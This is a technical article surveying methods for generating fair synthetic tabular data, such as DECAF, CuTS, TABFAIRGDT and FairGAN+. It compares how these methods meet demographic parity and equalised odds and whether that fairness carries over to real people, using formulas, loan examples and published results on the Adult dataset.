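Their generator, FLIP, has an encoder that compresses each record into a list of numbers and a decoder that turns such lists back into records. Once these are trained, a diffusion model learns to turn random noise into new lists for the decoder. The encoder and decoder train in two phases. They first learn to reproduce the data accurately, and then continue with a loss of this form:

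D(encoding after phase one, current encoding) + λD′(encoding of Group 0, encoding of Group 1)

The first term penalises departures from what the network has learned, and the second brings the groups' encodings closer together. For D′, Hyrup and colleagues use the negative of a similarity score called centred kernel alignment, which is a normalised version of the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion. The criterion starts from two tables, K and L, that hold the similarity of every pair among n items:

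HSIC(K, L) = tr(KHLH)/(n − 1)²

H is a matrix that subtracts averages, and tr adds up the diagonal entries of the product. The result is large when pairs that are similar according to K are also similar according to L. Dividing it by the square root of HSIC(K, K) × HSIC(L, L) normalises it. In FLIP, the items are the network's internal units. One table describes how these units vary together in Group 0 and the other how they vary together in Group 1, so a score of 1 means that the patterns match.

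A matching pattern is a weaker condition than independence. In the linear version of the score, doubling every unit's activation in one group would change that group's encodings but leave the alignment unchanged. Hyrup and colleagues apply the penalty to the encoding, the decoder's output and each reconstructed column, so it constrains features in general, including the eventual label. On the Adult dataset, sex became harder to recover from the other columns as λ rose to 4. Above 4, the scores for recovering sex levelled off while data quality kept falling.

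### Penalising the gap in the labels

TabFairGAN, which dates from 2021, constrains the labels more directly. According to the description in *TABFAIRGDT*, it first trains as an ordinary generative adversarial network and then continues with a loss that includes demographic parity. In its simplest form, such a loss is

realism loss + λ × |P(Y = 1 | A = 0) − P(Y = 1 | A = 1)|

where the probabilities are shares in a batch of generated records. A batch that resembled the loan data would have a penalty of 0.30λ. Training adjusts the generator's weights in small steps, so the penalty must also change smoothly. A yes-or-no label changes in jumps, but the generator's estimated probability of a "yes" does not, so the penalty can use that probability or a smooth approximation to the label.

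This kind of penalty takes little compute and needs no adversary, but it does not determine how the generator closes the gap. The generator could produce more repayers in Group 0, produce fewer in Group 1, or assign the same records to different groups. All of these reduce the penalty, but they may not remove the link between postcode and repayment.

Changing the whole network to correct one column can also damage other columns. In the version of Adult that *TABFAIRGDT* uses, no man has the family role "wife" and no woman has the role "husband". TabFairGAN and several other fair generators produced many synthetic records with these combinations. *TABFAIRGDT* suggests that impossible combinations might improve fairness scores by confusing classifiers. Such combinations would be a serious defect in medical data, where some conditions occur in only one sex.

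### Cutting edges in a causal graph

DECAF, which van Breugel and colleagues published in 2021, constrains how the label depends on the features. It requires a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow, or edge, runs from each variable to the variables it directly influences. Each variable has its own small generator, which receives the values of its direct causes and random noise. In a loan dataset, the generator for "repaid" might receive postcode, savings and income. DECAF generates each record in causal order, starting with variables that have no causes in the graph, such as age, and a discriminator evaluates the complete record.

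DECAF is trained without a fairness constraint, so it first learns to reproduce the data, including their bias. It corrects for this bias when it generates new records. Because this step needs no retraining, a publisher can use one trained model to produce several datasets, each meeting a different definition of fairness.

To decide which edges to cut, van Breugel and colleagues start with the best possible predictor of the label. This predictor needs only the label's Markov boundary, the smallest set of variables that makes all the others redundant. In a causal graph, the boundary contains the label's direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. If none of these variables is connected with the protected attribute in the real population, a prediction based on them can't be either. For demographic parity, the method therefore cuts the edge between the label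 and every variable in the boundary that is connected with the protected attribute.

DECAF cuts an edge into the label by giving the label's generator a substitute value in place of the real input, and it leaves the features unchanged. Suppose DECAF has produced an applicant from a poor postcode. After the cut, the generator for "repaid" receives a postcode drawn at random from the whole dataset, while the record still shows the applicant's own. The synthetic label no longer depends on postcode, so postcode does not help a classifier trained on these data to predict it.

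The publisher also chooses how to pick the substitute values. If the edge runs from ethnicity to loan approval, random substitutes give some people in every group the treatment of the disadvantaged group. The alternative is to use the advantaged group's value for everyone. Van Breugel and colleagues compared the two methods on credit data after adding bias against one ethnic group. Both removed the direct influence of ethnicity equally well, but using the advantaged group's value produced more realistic records when judged against the original, unbiased data.

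On Adult, demographic parity between men and women required cutting seven edges into income, from sex, marital status, relationship, education, occupation, type of employer and weekly hours. In the graph used, sex influences each of the other six directly or through other variables. An edge from race to income remained because sex was the only protected attribute in the experiment, so the generated income label could depend on race but not on education.

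They compared this version with two milder ones. The first cut only the edge from sex to income. The second also cut the edges from marital status and relationship, treating education, occupation, employer type and hours as legitimate reasons for a difference. They trained a small neural network on each version's synthetic records, tested it on 2,000 real ones, and repeated the experiment ten times.

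AUROC in the table below is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen high earner a higher score than a randomly chosen low earner, so guessing gives 0.5. Realism is the share of synthetic records that resemble real ones, and coverage is the share of the real data's variety that the synthetic records reproduce.

| Training data | Realism | Coverage | AUROC | Demographic parity gap |
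|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real records | 0.920 | 0.936 | 0.807 | 0.180 |
| DECAF, no edges cut | 0.780 | 0.920 | 0.781 | 0.198 |
| DECAF, edge from sex cut | 0.763 | 0.925 | 0.765 | 0.054 |
| DECAF, three edges cut | 0.743 | 0.875 | 0.769 | 0.039 |
| DECAF, all seven edges cut | 0.781 | 0.881 | 0.672 | 0.001 |
| FairGAN | 0.681 | 0.814 | 0.766 | 0.097 |

Cutting three edges removed most of the gap, reducing it from 0.198 to 0.039, and lowered AUROC by only 0.012. Removing almost all of the remaining gap lowered AUROC by another 0.097, because the label no longer depended on education, occupation or hours, which help to predict income. The records were just as realistic as before, as one would expect from a method that changes only the label.

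The effect on accuracy also depends on the test labels. In another experiment, van Breugel and colleagues took a credit dataset of 379 records and changed some approvals for one ethnic group to refusals. They trained DECAF on the altered data and measured AUROC for that group against the original decisions. AUROC was 0.713 with no edges cut and 0.875 with edges cut for demographic parity, while the parity gap fell from 0.511 to 0.011. Cutting edges improved accuracy here because the test labels did not contain the added bias. In the Adult experiment, the real test labels had the same kind of gap as the training data, so a classifier that did not reproduce it made more mistakes.

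The graph may be wrong. Van Breugel and colleagues took the Adult graph from earlier research, and for the credit data they used software that infers a graph from statistical patterns. For demographic parity, the graph must correctly show which variables in the label's Markov boundary are connected with the protected attribute, but some arrows can point the wrong way. If the graph misses such a connection, the publisher will leave a proxy in place.

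### Redrawing the labels

Krchova and colleagues, who work at the synthetic data company MOSTLY AI, left the generator alone and constrained the labels afterwards. Their method has four steps:

1. Generate synthetic records in the usual way.
2. Train a classifier on them and use it to score each record with its probability of a positive label.
3. Find a function that transforms the disadvantaged group's scores so that their distribution matches that of the advantaged group.
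4. Draw new labels for the disadvantaged group, using the transformed scores as probabilities.

These new labels are repaired labels, which a generator has changed or resampled to meet a fairness constraint. To find the function in the third step, Krchova and colleagues take 100 evenly spaced quantiles of each group's scores and fit a linear function from one set to the other, so the match is approximate.

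Suppose half of Group 0's loan applicants have a score of 0.1 and half have 0.5, while in Group 1 half have 0.4 and half have 0.8. The averages are 0.3 and 0.6, the same as the base rates in the original example. Adding 0.3 to every score in Group 0 makes the two groups' score distributions identical. When the generator draws new labels from these scores, about 60% of Group 0 will be labelled as repayers.

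The user can also apply the correction in part:

new score = λ × transformed score + (1 − λ) × old score

With λ = 0.5, Group 0's scores become 0.25 and 0.65, and the gap in the labels falls from 0.30 to 0.15. The scores are adjusted after training, so the user can change λ, the label or the protected attribute without retraining the generator.

Matching whole distributions achieves more than matching averages. Lenders rarely know in advance which score they will require, and two groups with the same average score can have very different shares above a given cut-off. Krchova and colleagues therefore aim for "strong" demographic parity, which requires

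P(Z ≥ t | A = 0) = P(Z ≥ t | A = 1) for every cut-off t

where Z is the classifier's score. In the example, a cut-off of 0.6 would select half of each group after the full correction, and a cut-off of 0.3 would select everyone.

Krchova and colleagues only raised the disadvantaged group's scores in their experiments, but they note in their conference slides that a user can instead lower the advantaged group's scores or do some of both. Lowering Group 1's scores to 0.1 and 0.5 would leave about 30% repayers in each group. Moving both groups' scores to the midpoints, 0.25 and 0.65, would give 45%. All three options satisfy demographic parity equally well, so the metric can't be used to choose between them, even though a classifier trained on the data with raised scores would probably approve far more people than one trained on the data with lowered scores.

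Krchova and colleagues measured the gap on Adult at 101 cut-offs, using real records held out from training. With the classifier XGBoost, the average gap fell from 0.198 without a correction to 0.094 at half strength and 0.013 at full strength. AUROC fell from 0.920 to 0.911 and then to 0.889. The second half of the correction therefore lowered AUROC by more than twice as much as the first. Removing the last few edges in DECAF had a similar effect.

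The overall loss of 0.031 is much smaller than DECAF's 0.109, although the experiments used different classifiers and measured the gap differently. One likely reason is that shifting scores preserves the order of people within each group. A woman with more education can still have a higher chance of a positive label than a woman with less, whereas DECAF removed education's effect on the label.

However, the repaired labels depend directly on group membership. An applicant whose features imply a score of 0.5 keeps that score in Group 1 but receives 0.8 in Group 0. A classifier can fully reproduce this difference only if its inputs include the applicant's group or proxies from which it can be inferred. This is a problem wherever the law or a lender's policy keeps group membership out of the decision.

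*TABFAIRGDT* (2025) also repairs only the labels, but it changes them in parts of the data selected using the features. Its generator produces one column at a time with decision trees. Each tree sorts records by the columns already generated into final groups, called leaves, and draws each record's next value from the real values in its leaf. The protected attribute comes after all the other features, and the label comes last. Because the fairness step affects only the label, the method produced no records of male wives or female husbands on the Adult dataset.

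To choose which leaves to alter, the algorithm treats each leaf as a rule that gives all its members the more common label. It calculates how much the gap and the accuracy would change if that label were reversed. Suppose a leaf contains 15 of Group 1's 100 loan applicants and 5 of Group 0's 100, and 12 of these 20 people would repay. Changing the leaf's label from "repays" to "defaults" would reduce the gap by 0.10 and increase the errors from 8 to 12, which lowers accuracy over the 200 applicants by 2 percentage points. The algorithm picks the leaves that shrink the gap most per unit of accuracy lost first, and stops when the calculated gap reaches zero.

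It then adjusts the probabilities in the chosen leaves instead of reversing their labels outright. If p is the share of positive labels in a leaf, the new share is

p(1 − λ) + (1 − p)λ

For the leaf above, p is 0.6. The new share is 0.54 with λ = 0.3 and 0.4 with λ = 1.

In tests on six datasets, this reduced the demographic parity gap on real records by 48% on average, while AUROC fell by less than 2%. On Adult, the gap fell from 0.178 to 0.078. Part of the remaining gap may be due to how the algorithm selects leaves. It selects them as if each leaf's labels changed from entirely positive to entirely negative, but the labels it draws change much less. In the example, the share of positive labels falls by only 0.2, so the leaf reduces the gap by 0.02 instead of 0.10.

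*TABFAIRGDT* has a clearer advantage in speed. For 10,000 records with ten features, it took about one second on an ordinary processor, while TabFairGAN took 72 seconds with a graphics card.

### Training a classifier inside the loop

*CuTS* (Vero, Balunović and Vechev, 2024) constrains a classifier's predictions, whereas the methods so far change the data and rely on classifiers trained on it to reflect the change. The generator first learns to reproduce how often combinations of three columns occur in the real table. The user then writes a short program listing other requirements, such as "nobody under 25 has a doctorate", and further training adjusts the generator to satisfy them. The user can require a small demographic parity gap in the classifier's predictions by adding one line to this program.

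For this request, each step of the further training goes as follows. The generator produces a synthetic dataset, and a small classifier trains on it from scratch. CuTS applies the classifier to a reference dataset, normally the real training data, and computes the gap between the groups' predictions. Then it works out how a small change in the generator would have altered the synthetic records, how these would have altered the trained classifier, and how that would have altered the gap. The last calculation is possible because the classifier is differentiable, meaning that its output responds smoothly to changes in its weights and training data. Finally, the generator's weights move in the direction that reduces

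mismatch with the real table + λ × gap in the classifier's predictions

If the generator is differentially private, the reference dataset is a synthetic sample that it produced before the further training. Using the real records again would reveal more about the people in them.

Vero and colleagues tested the generated data for Adult by training XGBoost on it, a different model from the small classifier inside the loop. XGBoost trained on the real data had an accuracy of 85.4% and a demographic parity gap of 0.18. With data from CuTS, the figures were 82.1% and 0.01, and with data from TabFairGAN they were 79.8% and 0.02. Data from DECAF gave a gap of 0.08 and an accuracy of 66.8%, which is lower than predicting the most common label for everyone, since about 75% of the people in the dataset have that label. With a strong guarantee of differential privacy, CuTS reached 80.9% with a gap of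 0.01.

CuTS can also constrain the labels alone. When Vero and colleagues asked for zero correlation between sex and salary in the synthetic table, the correlation shrank from −0.2 to −0.01 and XGBoost's accuracy was 84.9%. Accuracy was almost 3 percentage points lower when they constrained predictions instead. However, constraining the labels does not specify how a classifier should treat real men and women.

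The main weakness of the approach is that the generator trains against one kind of classifier, and other people will use different ones. XGBoost gave good results in the original experiments, but when *TABFAIRGDT* tested CuTS on Adult with LightGBM, a similar tree-based classifier, the gap was 0.145. CuTS is also slow, taking almost 15 minutes on the dataset that took *TABFAIRGDT* one second.

### Asking a language model

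In *FairTabGen*, Nagesh, Shakibhamedan and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024, instead of training a generator. They gave it 200 records from the hospital database MIMIC-IV and asked it to write new ones in batches of 100. The label was whether a patient stayed in hospital for more than four days, and the protected attribute was race, recorded as either white or Black.

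The prompt assigns each column a causal role. Race is the sensitive attribute, age and sex are confounders, and 23 clinical features are mediators, through which race might affect the length of stay. The prompt also includes an instruction to generate records that mirror the examples "in causal fairness" and in their distributions, while being as diverse as possible. It does not mention demographic parity or limit any gap, and no fairness measurement is used to adjust the generation. It therefore imposes none of the constraints on labels, features or predictions that the other methods use, and any improvement depends on how the model interprets the request.

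The share of Black patients rose from 18% in the real records to 49% in the synthetic ones. Equal group sizes do not produce demographic parity by themselves, but when Nagesh and colleagues trained XGBoost on the synthetic records and tested it on real patients, the gap was only 0.001, compared with 0.065 for a classifier trained on real data. But AUROC fell from 0.851 to 0.644, so much of the apparent fairness may come from weak prediction. DECAF, which they tested on the same database, had a gap of 0.012 and an AUROC of 0.816.

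## How is a generator made to meet equalised odds or equality of opportunity?

Equalised odds and equality of opportunity compare predictions with real outcomes, but a dataset contains only outcomes. Van Breugel and colleagues, who built DECAF, therefore concluded that some fairness definitions "are not compatible with fair synthetic data generation", and gave equality of opportunity as an example. If they are right, a publisher can offer demographic parity but must leave the other two metrics to whoever trains the classifier. Other researchers have tried to get around this by constraining the features instead of the labels, training a classifier together with the generator, or controlling how many records of each kind the generator produces.

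### The missing prediction

One way to apply a metric to a dataset is to treat the labels as predictions. Abroshan, Elliott and Khalili (2024), in *Imposing Fairness Constraints in Synthetic Data Generation*, recommend this for demographic parity. They point out that a user can always build an unfair classifier, for instance by accepting only men, whatever the data look like. A publisher can only make sure that the most accurate classifier is also a fair one. They proved that if the gap in the synthetic labels is δ and a classifier's error rate on synthetic records is ε, its demographic parity gap on those records is at most

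δ + ε(1/P(A = 0) + 1/P(A = 1))

With groups of equal size, no gap in the labels and an error rate of 5%, the limit is 0.20.

This approach doesn't work for equalised odds. Putting Y in place of Ŷ in the definition gives

P(Y = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = 1 and P(Y = 1 | Y = 0, A = a) = 0

Every dataset, however biased, has a true positive rate of 1 and a false positive rate of 0 in every group, so a generator can satisfy the constraint without correcting any bias.

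A nearly perfect classifier nearly meets equalised odds. If a classifier is wrong about one person in each group of 100 loan applicants, the groups' true positive rates can differ by at most 0.033 and their false positive rates by at most 0.025. But good classifiers are wrong about roughly 15% of the people in the Adult dataset, and the gaps depend on how those errors are distributed across the two groups.

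The objection from van Breugel and colleagues is too broad, though. Demographic parity is also a property of predictions. They handle it by considering only the best possible predictor, and the same can be done for equalised odds. Their rule for cutting edges can also be adapted, so that the generator keeps an edge between the label and a feature only if that feature is unrelated to the protected attribute among real people with the same label.

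This rule would remove too many edges. If group membership and income both influence repayment, repayers in the group with the lower base rate will tend to have higher incomes, even when the groups have the same incomes overall, because they needed more in their favour to repay. Income is then related to group among repayers, so its edge must be removed. The same holds for every other direct cause of repayment. Only consequences of the label could stay, and a lender has few of those when someone applies for a loan.

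### Matching the features within each label

A generator can also change the features, so that people with the same label look alike whichever group they belong to. If X stands for all the features except group membership, the condition is

P(X = x | A = 0, Y = y) = P(X = x | A = 1, Y = y) for every x and y

This is enough for equalised odds on the synthetic records. Let f(x) be the probability that a classifier selects someone with features x. Then

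P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = y) = Σ f(x) P(X = x | A = a, Y = y) = Σ f(x) P(X = x | Y = y)

where the sums run over all values of x. The last expression doesn't depend on a, so the true and false positive rates are equal across groups. The proof works for any f, so the publisher doesn't need to know which classifier people will use. It also allows the base rates to differ.

FairGAN's adversary imposes this condition along with another one. Abroshan and colleagues split its target into two parts:

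I(X, Y; A) = I(Y; A) + I(X; A | Y)

I is mutual information, which measures how much information one variable gives about another and is zero when they are independent. The first term on the right is zero when the labels meet demographic parity, and the second is zero when the features match across groups within each label. Abroshan and colleagues see no natural reason to impose the second condition. For equalised odds, however, the second term matters and a generator can ignore the first.

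Suppose that in both groups of loan applicants, 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters have savings. A lender who approves everyone with savings has a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2 in each group, like the original loan classifier.

The proof fails if the classifier uses group membership. Of the applicants with savings, 48 out of 56 in Group 1 repay (86%), compared with 24 out of 38 in Group 0 (63%). A lender who uses the group column and requires at least a 70% chance of repayment would approve savers in Group 1 and nobody in Group 0. The publisher could delete the group column, or equalise the base rates as well, which restores FairGAN's stricter condition.

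A more serious problem is that the real features may not match. Hardt and colleagues give an example in which group membership (A) influences wealth, and wealth determines the chance of repayment (Y). They code both A and Y as −1 or 1. Among real people with a given A and Y, wealth is normally distributed with mean A + Y and standard deviation 1. A generator could make the groups match by subtracting A from each person's wealth, which lowers it by one unit in the richer group and raises it by one unit in the poorer group. A classifier trained on these records would approve people with wealth above zero. In both synthetic groups, it would approve 84% of repayers and 16% of defaulters.

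For real applicants with their actual wealth, the same classifier would approve 98% of repayers in the richer group and 50% in the poorer group. It would approve 50% of defaulters in the richer group and 2% in the poorer group. Both gaps are 0.48, but they were zero on the synthetic data.

### Penalising only the positive records

Equality of opportunity concerns only people with a positive label, so one could apply a fairness penalty to positive records alone. In *Fairness GAN*, Sattigeri, Hoffman and colleagues (2018) tried this with images, such as celebrity faces that annotators had labelled as attractive or not. Their generator takes a group and random noise and produces an image and a label. A discriminator with four outputs estimates whether the image and label together are real and whether the image alone is real, and predicts the group from the image and, separately, from the label.

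In the version for demographic parity, the generator minimises

S_xy + S_x − C_x + C_y

S_xy = E[log P(fake | x, y)]

S_x = E[log P(fake | x)]

C_x = E[log P(A = a | x)]

C_y = E[log P(A = a | y)]

Each average is over generated records. The two S terms reward realism. C_x has a minus sign, so the generator does better when its images reveal the group. Sattigeri and colleagues included this term to help the generator produce plausible images. C_y penalises labels that reveal the group.

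The discriminator maximises

S_xy + S_x + S_xy(real) + S_x(real) + C_x(real) + C_y(real)

The terms marked "real" are averages over real records. In the two S terms among them, the discriminator must classify the records as real. It therefore learns to predict the group from real labels only.

For equality of opportunity, the generator's loss becomes

S_xy + S_x − C_x + E[y log P(A = a | y)]

The added factor y switches the penalty off when the generated label is 0. Sattigeri and colleagues left equalised odds for future work.

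This penalty is not equality of opportunity. If labels are either 0 or 1, the discriminator's guess is the same for every positive record, since it sees nothing but the label. Write q_a for its estimate of P(A = a | Y = 1), and s_a for the share of positive labels that the generator produces in group a. The last term is then

P(A = 0) s_0 log q_0 + P(A = 1) s_1 log q_1

The generator can affect the formula's value only by changing how many positive labels each group gets, because the formula contains no features, predictions or true positive rates.

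In the loan data, two thirds of repayers belong to Group 1, so q_1 is 0.67 and q_0 is 0.33. Their logarithms are −0.41 and −1.10. The generator can lower its loss by labelling more people as repayers in either group, and the incentive is 2.7 times as strong in Group 0. This may narrow the gap in base rates, but only the realism terms stop the generator from overshooting. C_x also rewards differences between the groups' images, which makes it harder to match the features within each label.

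Sattigeri and colleagues used a continuous label to make training easier, so this algebra describes their system only approximately. Their method narrowed the gap in true positive rates on three of their four datasets, but there is no reason, based on the loss, to expect this in general.

### Showing the adversary the true label

Sattigeri and colleagues borrowed the idea of restricting the penalty from work on classifiers, where it makes more sense because each record has both a true label and a prediction. Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, train a classifier against an adversary that guesses the protected attribute. What the adversary sees depends on the metric:

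- For demographic parity, it sees the prediction.
- For equalised odds, it sees the prediction and the true label.
- For equality of opportunity, it sees the prediction and trains only on people whose true label is positive.

When base rates are unequal, the true label alone gives the adversary some information about the group. Given that a loan applicant repaid, it can guess Group 1 and be right two times out of three. Equalised odds allows this and requires only that the prediction add no further information.

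Zhang and colleagues express this with entropy, a measure of uncertainty. In the loan data, the uncertainty about a person's group that remains after seeing the label, H(A | Y), is 0.933 bits. If the best possible adversary still faces 0.933 bits of uncertainty after seeing the prediction as well, then

H(A | Ŷ, Y) = H(A | Y)

This equation holds only if the prediction and the group are independent among people with the same label, which is the definition of equalised odds.

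To get there, each training step moves the classifier's weights against the direction

∇L_P − proj(∇L_P onto ∇L_A) − α∇L_A

L_P is the classifier's loss and L_A is the adversary's. The first term updates the classifier to make its predictions more accurate. The second removes any part of that update that would help the adversary, and the third increases the adversary's loss, with a strength α that the user sets. Zhang and colleagues report that the classifier came within 1% of equalised odds on Adult. Their proof that training ends in a fair classifier assumes that training converges and that the losses have convenient shapes, and they acknowledge that neural networks rarely meet the second assumption.

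A generator could be trained against the same kind of adversary, with the features in place of the prediction. If the features and label together give no more information about the group than the label alone, the features have the same distribution in every group among records with the same label. Any classifier that does not use the group would then satisfy equalised odds on the synthetic records, but the features of real records with the same label could still differ between groups.

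### Training a classifier alongside the generator

Xu and colleagues added a classifier to FairGAN in *FairGAN+* (2019). Two years before DECAF, they had already argued that fair data alone cannot deliver equalised odds or equality of opportunity. FairGAN+ has a generator, a classifier η and three discriminators, with the combined objective

V₁ + λV₂ + μV₃

and a further term for the classifier's accuracy. V₁ makes the records realistic and V₂ makes the groups' records alike, much as in FairGAN. V₃ applies the chosen metric to the classifier. For equalised odds, it is

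V₃ = E_A=1[log D₃(η(x), y)] + E_A=0[log(1 − D₃(η(x), y))]

The third discriminator, D₃, guesses the group from the prediction η(x) and the true label y, as in Zhang and colleagues' work. For equality of opportunity, the averages include only people with y = 1, and for demographic parity D₃ uses only η(x). FairGAN+ therefore covers all three metrics, although Xu and colleagues tested only the versions for demographic parity and equalised odds.

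They tested several classifiers on real Adult records, with sex as the protected attribute. All figures except those in the first row are averages over five training runs.

| Classifier | True positive gap | False positive gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression trained on real data | 0.102 | 0.075 | 0.845 |
| Logistic regression trained on FairGAN's data | 0.147 | 0.036 | 0.826 |
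| Adversarial method of Zhang and colleagues | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.790 |
| FairGAN+, equalised odds version | 0.031 | 0.025 | 0.822 |

FairGAN's data halved the false positive gap but widened the true positive gap. In theory, FairGAN's adversary should make the features match between the sexes within each label. However, the generated records still contained a good deal of information about sex, and the test used real rather than generated features.

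The classifier in FairGAN+ did much better. However, V₃ constrains this classifier, not the generator, and the classifier learns from real records as well as generated ones. Its small gaps are therefore weak evidence that a new classifier trained on the synthetic data would also have small gaps. Xu and colleagues did not report that test for the equalised odds version.

It is also unclear how much the generator contributes to fairness. Zhang and colleagues' method has no generator, but its gaps were about the same size as those of FairGAN+, given that the true positive gap for FairGAN+ had a standard deviation of 0.032 across runs. FairGAN+ was 3 percentage points more accurate, which Xu and colleagues attribute to training the generator and classifier together.

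The synthetic dataset that comes with the equalised odds version nearly meets demographic parity in its labels, with a gap of 0.012 compared with 0.199 in the real data. This is because FairGAN+ draws each record's sex and label independently before generating the features. Choosing equalised odds would therefore not help a publisher who wanted to preserve different base rates.

CuTS comes closer to what such a publisher needs, because it passes information from a classifier's predictions back to the generator. Its reference records have labels, so its constraint could use gaps in true and false positive rates instead of the gap in selection rates. The constraint would then shape the data themselves, but it would still account for only one kind of classifier.

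Decision trees could supply the missing prediction with less computation. *TABFAIRGDT*, from 2025, already treats each leaf of its final tree as a rule that predicts the more common label. One could count how many repayers and defaulters these rules select in each group, and use the counts to choose which leaves to alter. As published, the algorithm uses only selection rates. FLIP, also from 2025, has no constraint specific to equalised odds, but it aims to make all other columns independent of the protected attribute, which would also make the features match across groups within each label.

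### Choosing how many records to generate

A simpler option is to keep the generator's design and choose how many records it produces for each combination of group and label. Panagiotou, Roy and Ntoutsi (2024), in *Synthetic Tabular Data Generation for Class Imbalance and Fairness*, compared four ways of doing this. Each time, they added synthetic records to the real ones and trained XGBoost on the combined data, leaving out the protected attribute.

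Suppose a bank has 1,000 applicants from Group 1 and only 100 from Group 0, with the same base rates as before. The four strategies would give roughly these totals:

| Strategy | Group 1 repayers | Group 1 defaulters | Group 0 repayers | Group 0 defaulters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real data only | 600 | 400 | 30 | 70 |
| Balance the labels in each group | 600 | 600 | 70 | 70 |
| Make all four combinations equal | 600 | 600 | 600 | 600 |
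| Make the groups equal in size | 600 | 400 | 300 | 700 |
| Copy the larger group's base rate | 600 | 400 | 105 | 70 |

None of these strategies imposes equalised odds. Adding more people of the same kind doesn't change a given classifier's true and false positive rates, only which classifier the training produces. A classifier can misjudge most of Group 0's repayers with little loss of overall accuracy if they make up 3% of the data, but the loss is larger once they make up a quarter.

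Panagiotou and colleagues tested the strategies on four datasets, with sex as the protected attribute and up to five generators per dataset. Their equalised odds score is the sum of the true positive and false positive gaps. On real test records, only 22 of the 76 combinations of dataset, strategy and generator had a lower score than XGBoost trained on the real data alone, and 23 had a smaller true positive gap.

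Copying the larger group's base rate worked best, lowering the equalised odds score in 10 of 19 cases. On the Adult dataset, it reduced the score from 0.122 with the real data to 0.079 with data from TVAE, a neural network generator. The true positive gap fell from 0.059 to 0.033, and accuracy fell from 86.8% to 85.7%. With CART, a decision-tree generator, the same strategy raised the score to 0.137 and nearly doubled the true positive gap, to 0.109. Panagiotou and colleagues still rate CART the best generator in most cases, largely because classifiers trained on its data predicted well.

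The strategy was more reliable on Adult when race was the protected attribute. All five generators lowered both scores, and the total for equalised odds fell from 0.092 to between 0.050 and 0.070. Many of the differences in the sex experiments are only a few thousandths, and the German credit dataset has just 1,000 records, so a fair part of the variation may be noise.

### Setting thresholds afterwards

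The main alternative to a fair generator is to leave the data unchanged and adjust the trained classifier. Hardt and colleagues proposed this when they introduced the two metrics. The adjustment requires a score for each person, such as an estimated chance of repayment, and a sample of people whose group and true label are known.

For equality of opportunity, the lender chooses a separate cut-off for each group so that the true positive rates match. Equalised odds is harder because the false positive rates must match too. As the cut-off varies, each group's rates trace a curve on the graph of true positive rate against false positive rate, and the two curves may never meet at a useful point. The lender can reach points below a curve by choosing at random between two cut-offs, as in the rules that Smola and Smola tested.

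The same idea works for a classifier that gives only yes-or-no answers. Take the earlier variation on the loan example, with a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2 in Group 1, and rates of 0.7 and 0.4 in Group 0. Random changes can't make decisions for Group 0 as accurate as those for Group 1, so the lender has to change Group 1's rates to 0.7 and 0.4. It would follow the classifier for a random half of Group 1, approve another 30% regardless and refuse the remaining 20%. Group 1 would then have 42 approved repayers instead of 48 and 16 approved defaulters instead of 8, while Group 0's results would stay the same.

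Equality of opportunity is less demanding than equalised odds. The lender could meet it by refusing a random eighth of the people it would have approved in Group 1, leaving 42 repayers and 7 defaulters approved. It could instead approve a random third of the people it would have refused in Group 0, which would add 3 repayers and 14 defaulters to those approved.

Hardt and colleagues estimated such costs using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with race as the protected attribute. They assumed a lender that breaks even on borrowers with an 82% chance of not defaulting. A single cut-off for everyone earned 99.3% of the profit from using the most profitable cut-off for each group, while equality of opportunity earned 92.8%, equalised odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%. Equalised odds reduced profit because it again limited the accuracy for every group to that of the group whose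 defaults were hardest to predict.

They also proved that if the score is the best possible estimate from the features and group membership, no classifier that meets the same metric in the real population can have a lower expected loss than this method, however it was trained. A fair generator can therefore improve on the accuracy of well-chosen thresholds only where the available score is poor. Choosing thresholds also requires only aggregate statistics about scores, groups and labels, which an organisation could compute with differential privacy.

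But the lender has to know each applicant's group when it decides, and be willing and legally able to treat the groups differently. A publisher can't make people who download a dataset do any of this. Users who have only synthetic records would also have to choose their thresholds on those records, and the thresholds would work on real people only if the generator had accurately reproduced how scores and labels are related in each group. For this purpose, a faithful copy of the biased data is more useful than a repaired one.

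## Does fairness in the generated data carry over to real people?

Fairness in the generated data does not reliably carry over. A classifier learns its rule from synthetic records but applies it to real people, whose features may differ between groups in ways that the synthetic records no longer show. A model trained only on differentially private data is also differentially private, but *Synthetic Data* (2022) points out that fairness has no such guarantee, since a predictor is fair only with respect to a particular distribution of features.

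### Fair with respect to which population?

Van Breugel and colleagues built this dependence into a definition that they call distributional fairness. It involves two distributions. P′ is the one that synthetic records come from, and P describes the people about whom the classifier will make decisions. P′ is fair with respect to P, for a chosen metric, if the best possible predictor of the label trained on P′ satisfies that metric when tested on P. For demographic parity, the condition is

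P(f*(X) = 1 | A = 0) = P(f*(X) = 1 | A = 1)

where f* is the best predictor learned from P′, and both probabilities are shares of people in P.

If the condition holds, users who optimise only for accuracy on the synthetic data will get a fair classifier, but a less accurate classifier is not guaranteed to be fair. The guarantee covers only the population P that the publisher chooses, normally the one behind the original data, so it no longer applies if a bank uses the classifier in another country. *Synthetic Data* describes creating a single dataset that is fair for every use within an organisation as an unsolved problem.

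If P and P′ are the same, the definition requires almost nothing, because random group labels satisfy it. Suppose postcode is the only feature in the loan data. Of the 200 applicants, 100 live in the north of the city, where 70 would repay, and 100 live in the south, where 20 would. Group 1 has 80 people in the north and 20 in the south, and Group 0 has 20 in the north and 80 in the south. Repayment depends only on the area, so the base rates are the usual 0.6 for Group 1 and 0.3 for Group 0.

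A publisher now shuffles the group column. On average, each group has 50 people from each area and 45 repayers. The most accurate classifier approves everyone in the north and refuses everyone in the south.

| Rate | Shuffled records: Group 1, Group 0 | Real applicants: Group 1, Group 0 | Gap on real applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.80, 0.20 | 0.60 |
| True positive rate | 0.78, 0.78 | 0.93, 0.47 | 0.47 |
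| False positive rate | 0.27, 0.27 | 0.60, 0.09 | 0.51 |

The classifier meets all three metrics on the shuffled records but none on real applicants. Its demographic parity gap there is 0.60, twice the gap in base rates, because it turns a difference in the chance of repayment into a yes-or-no decision.

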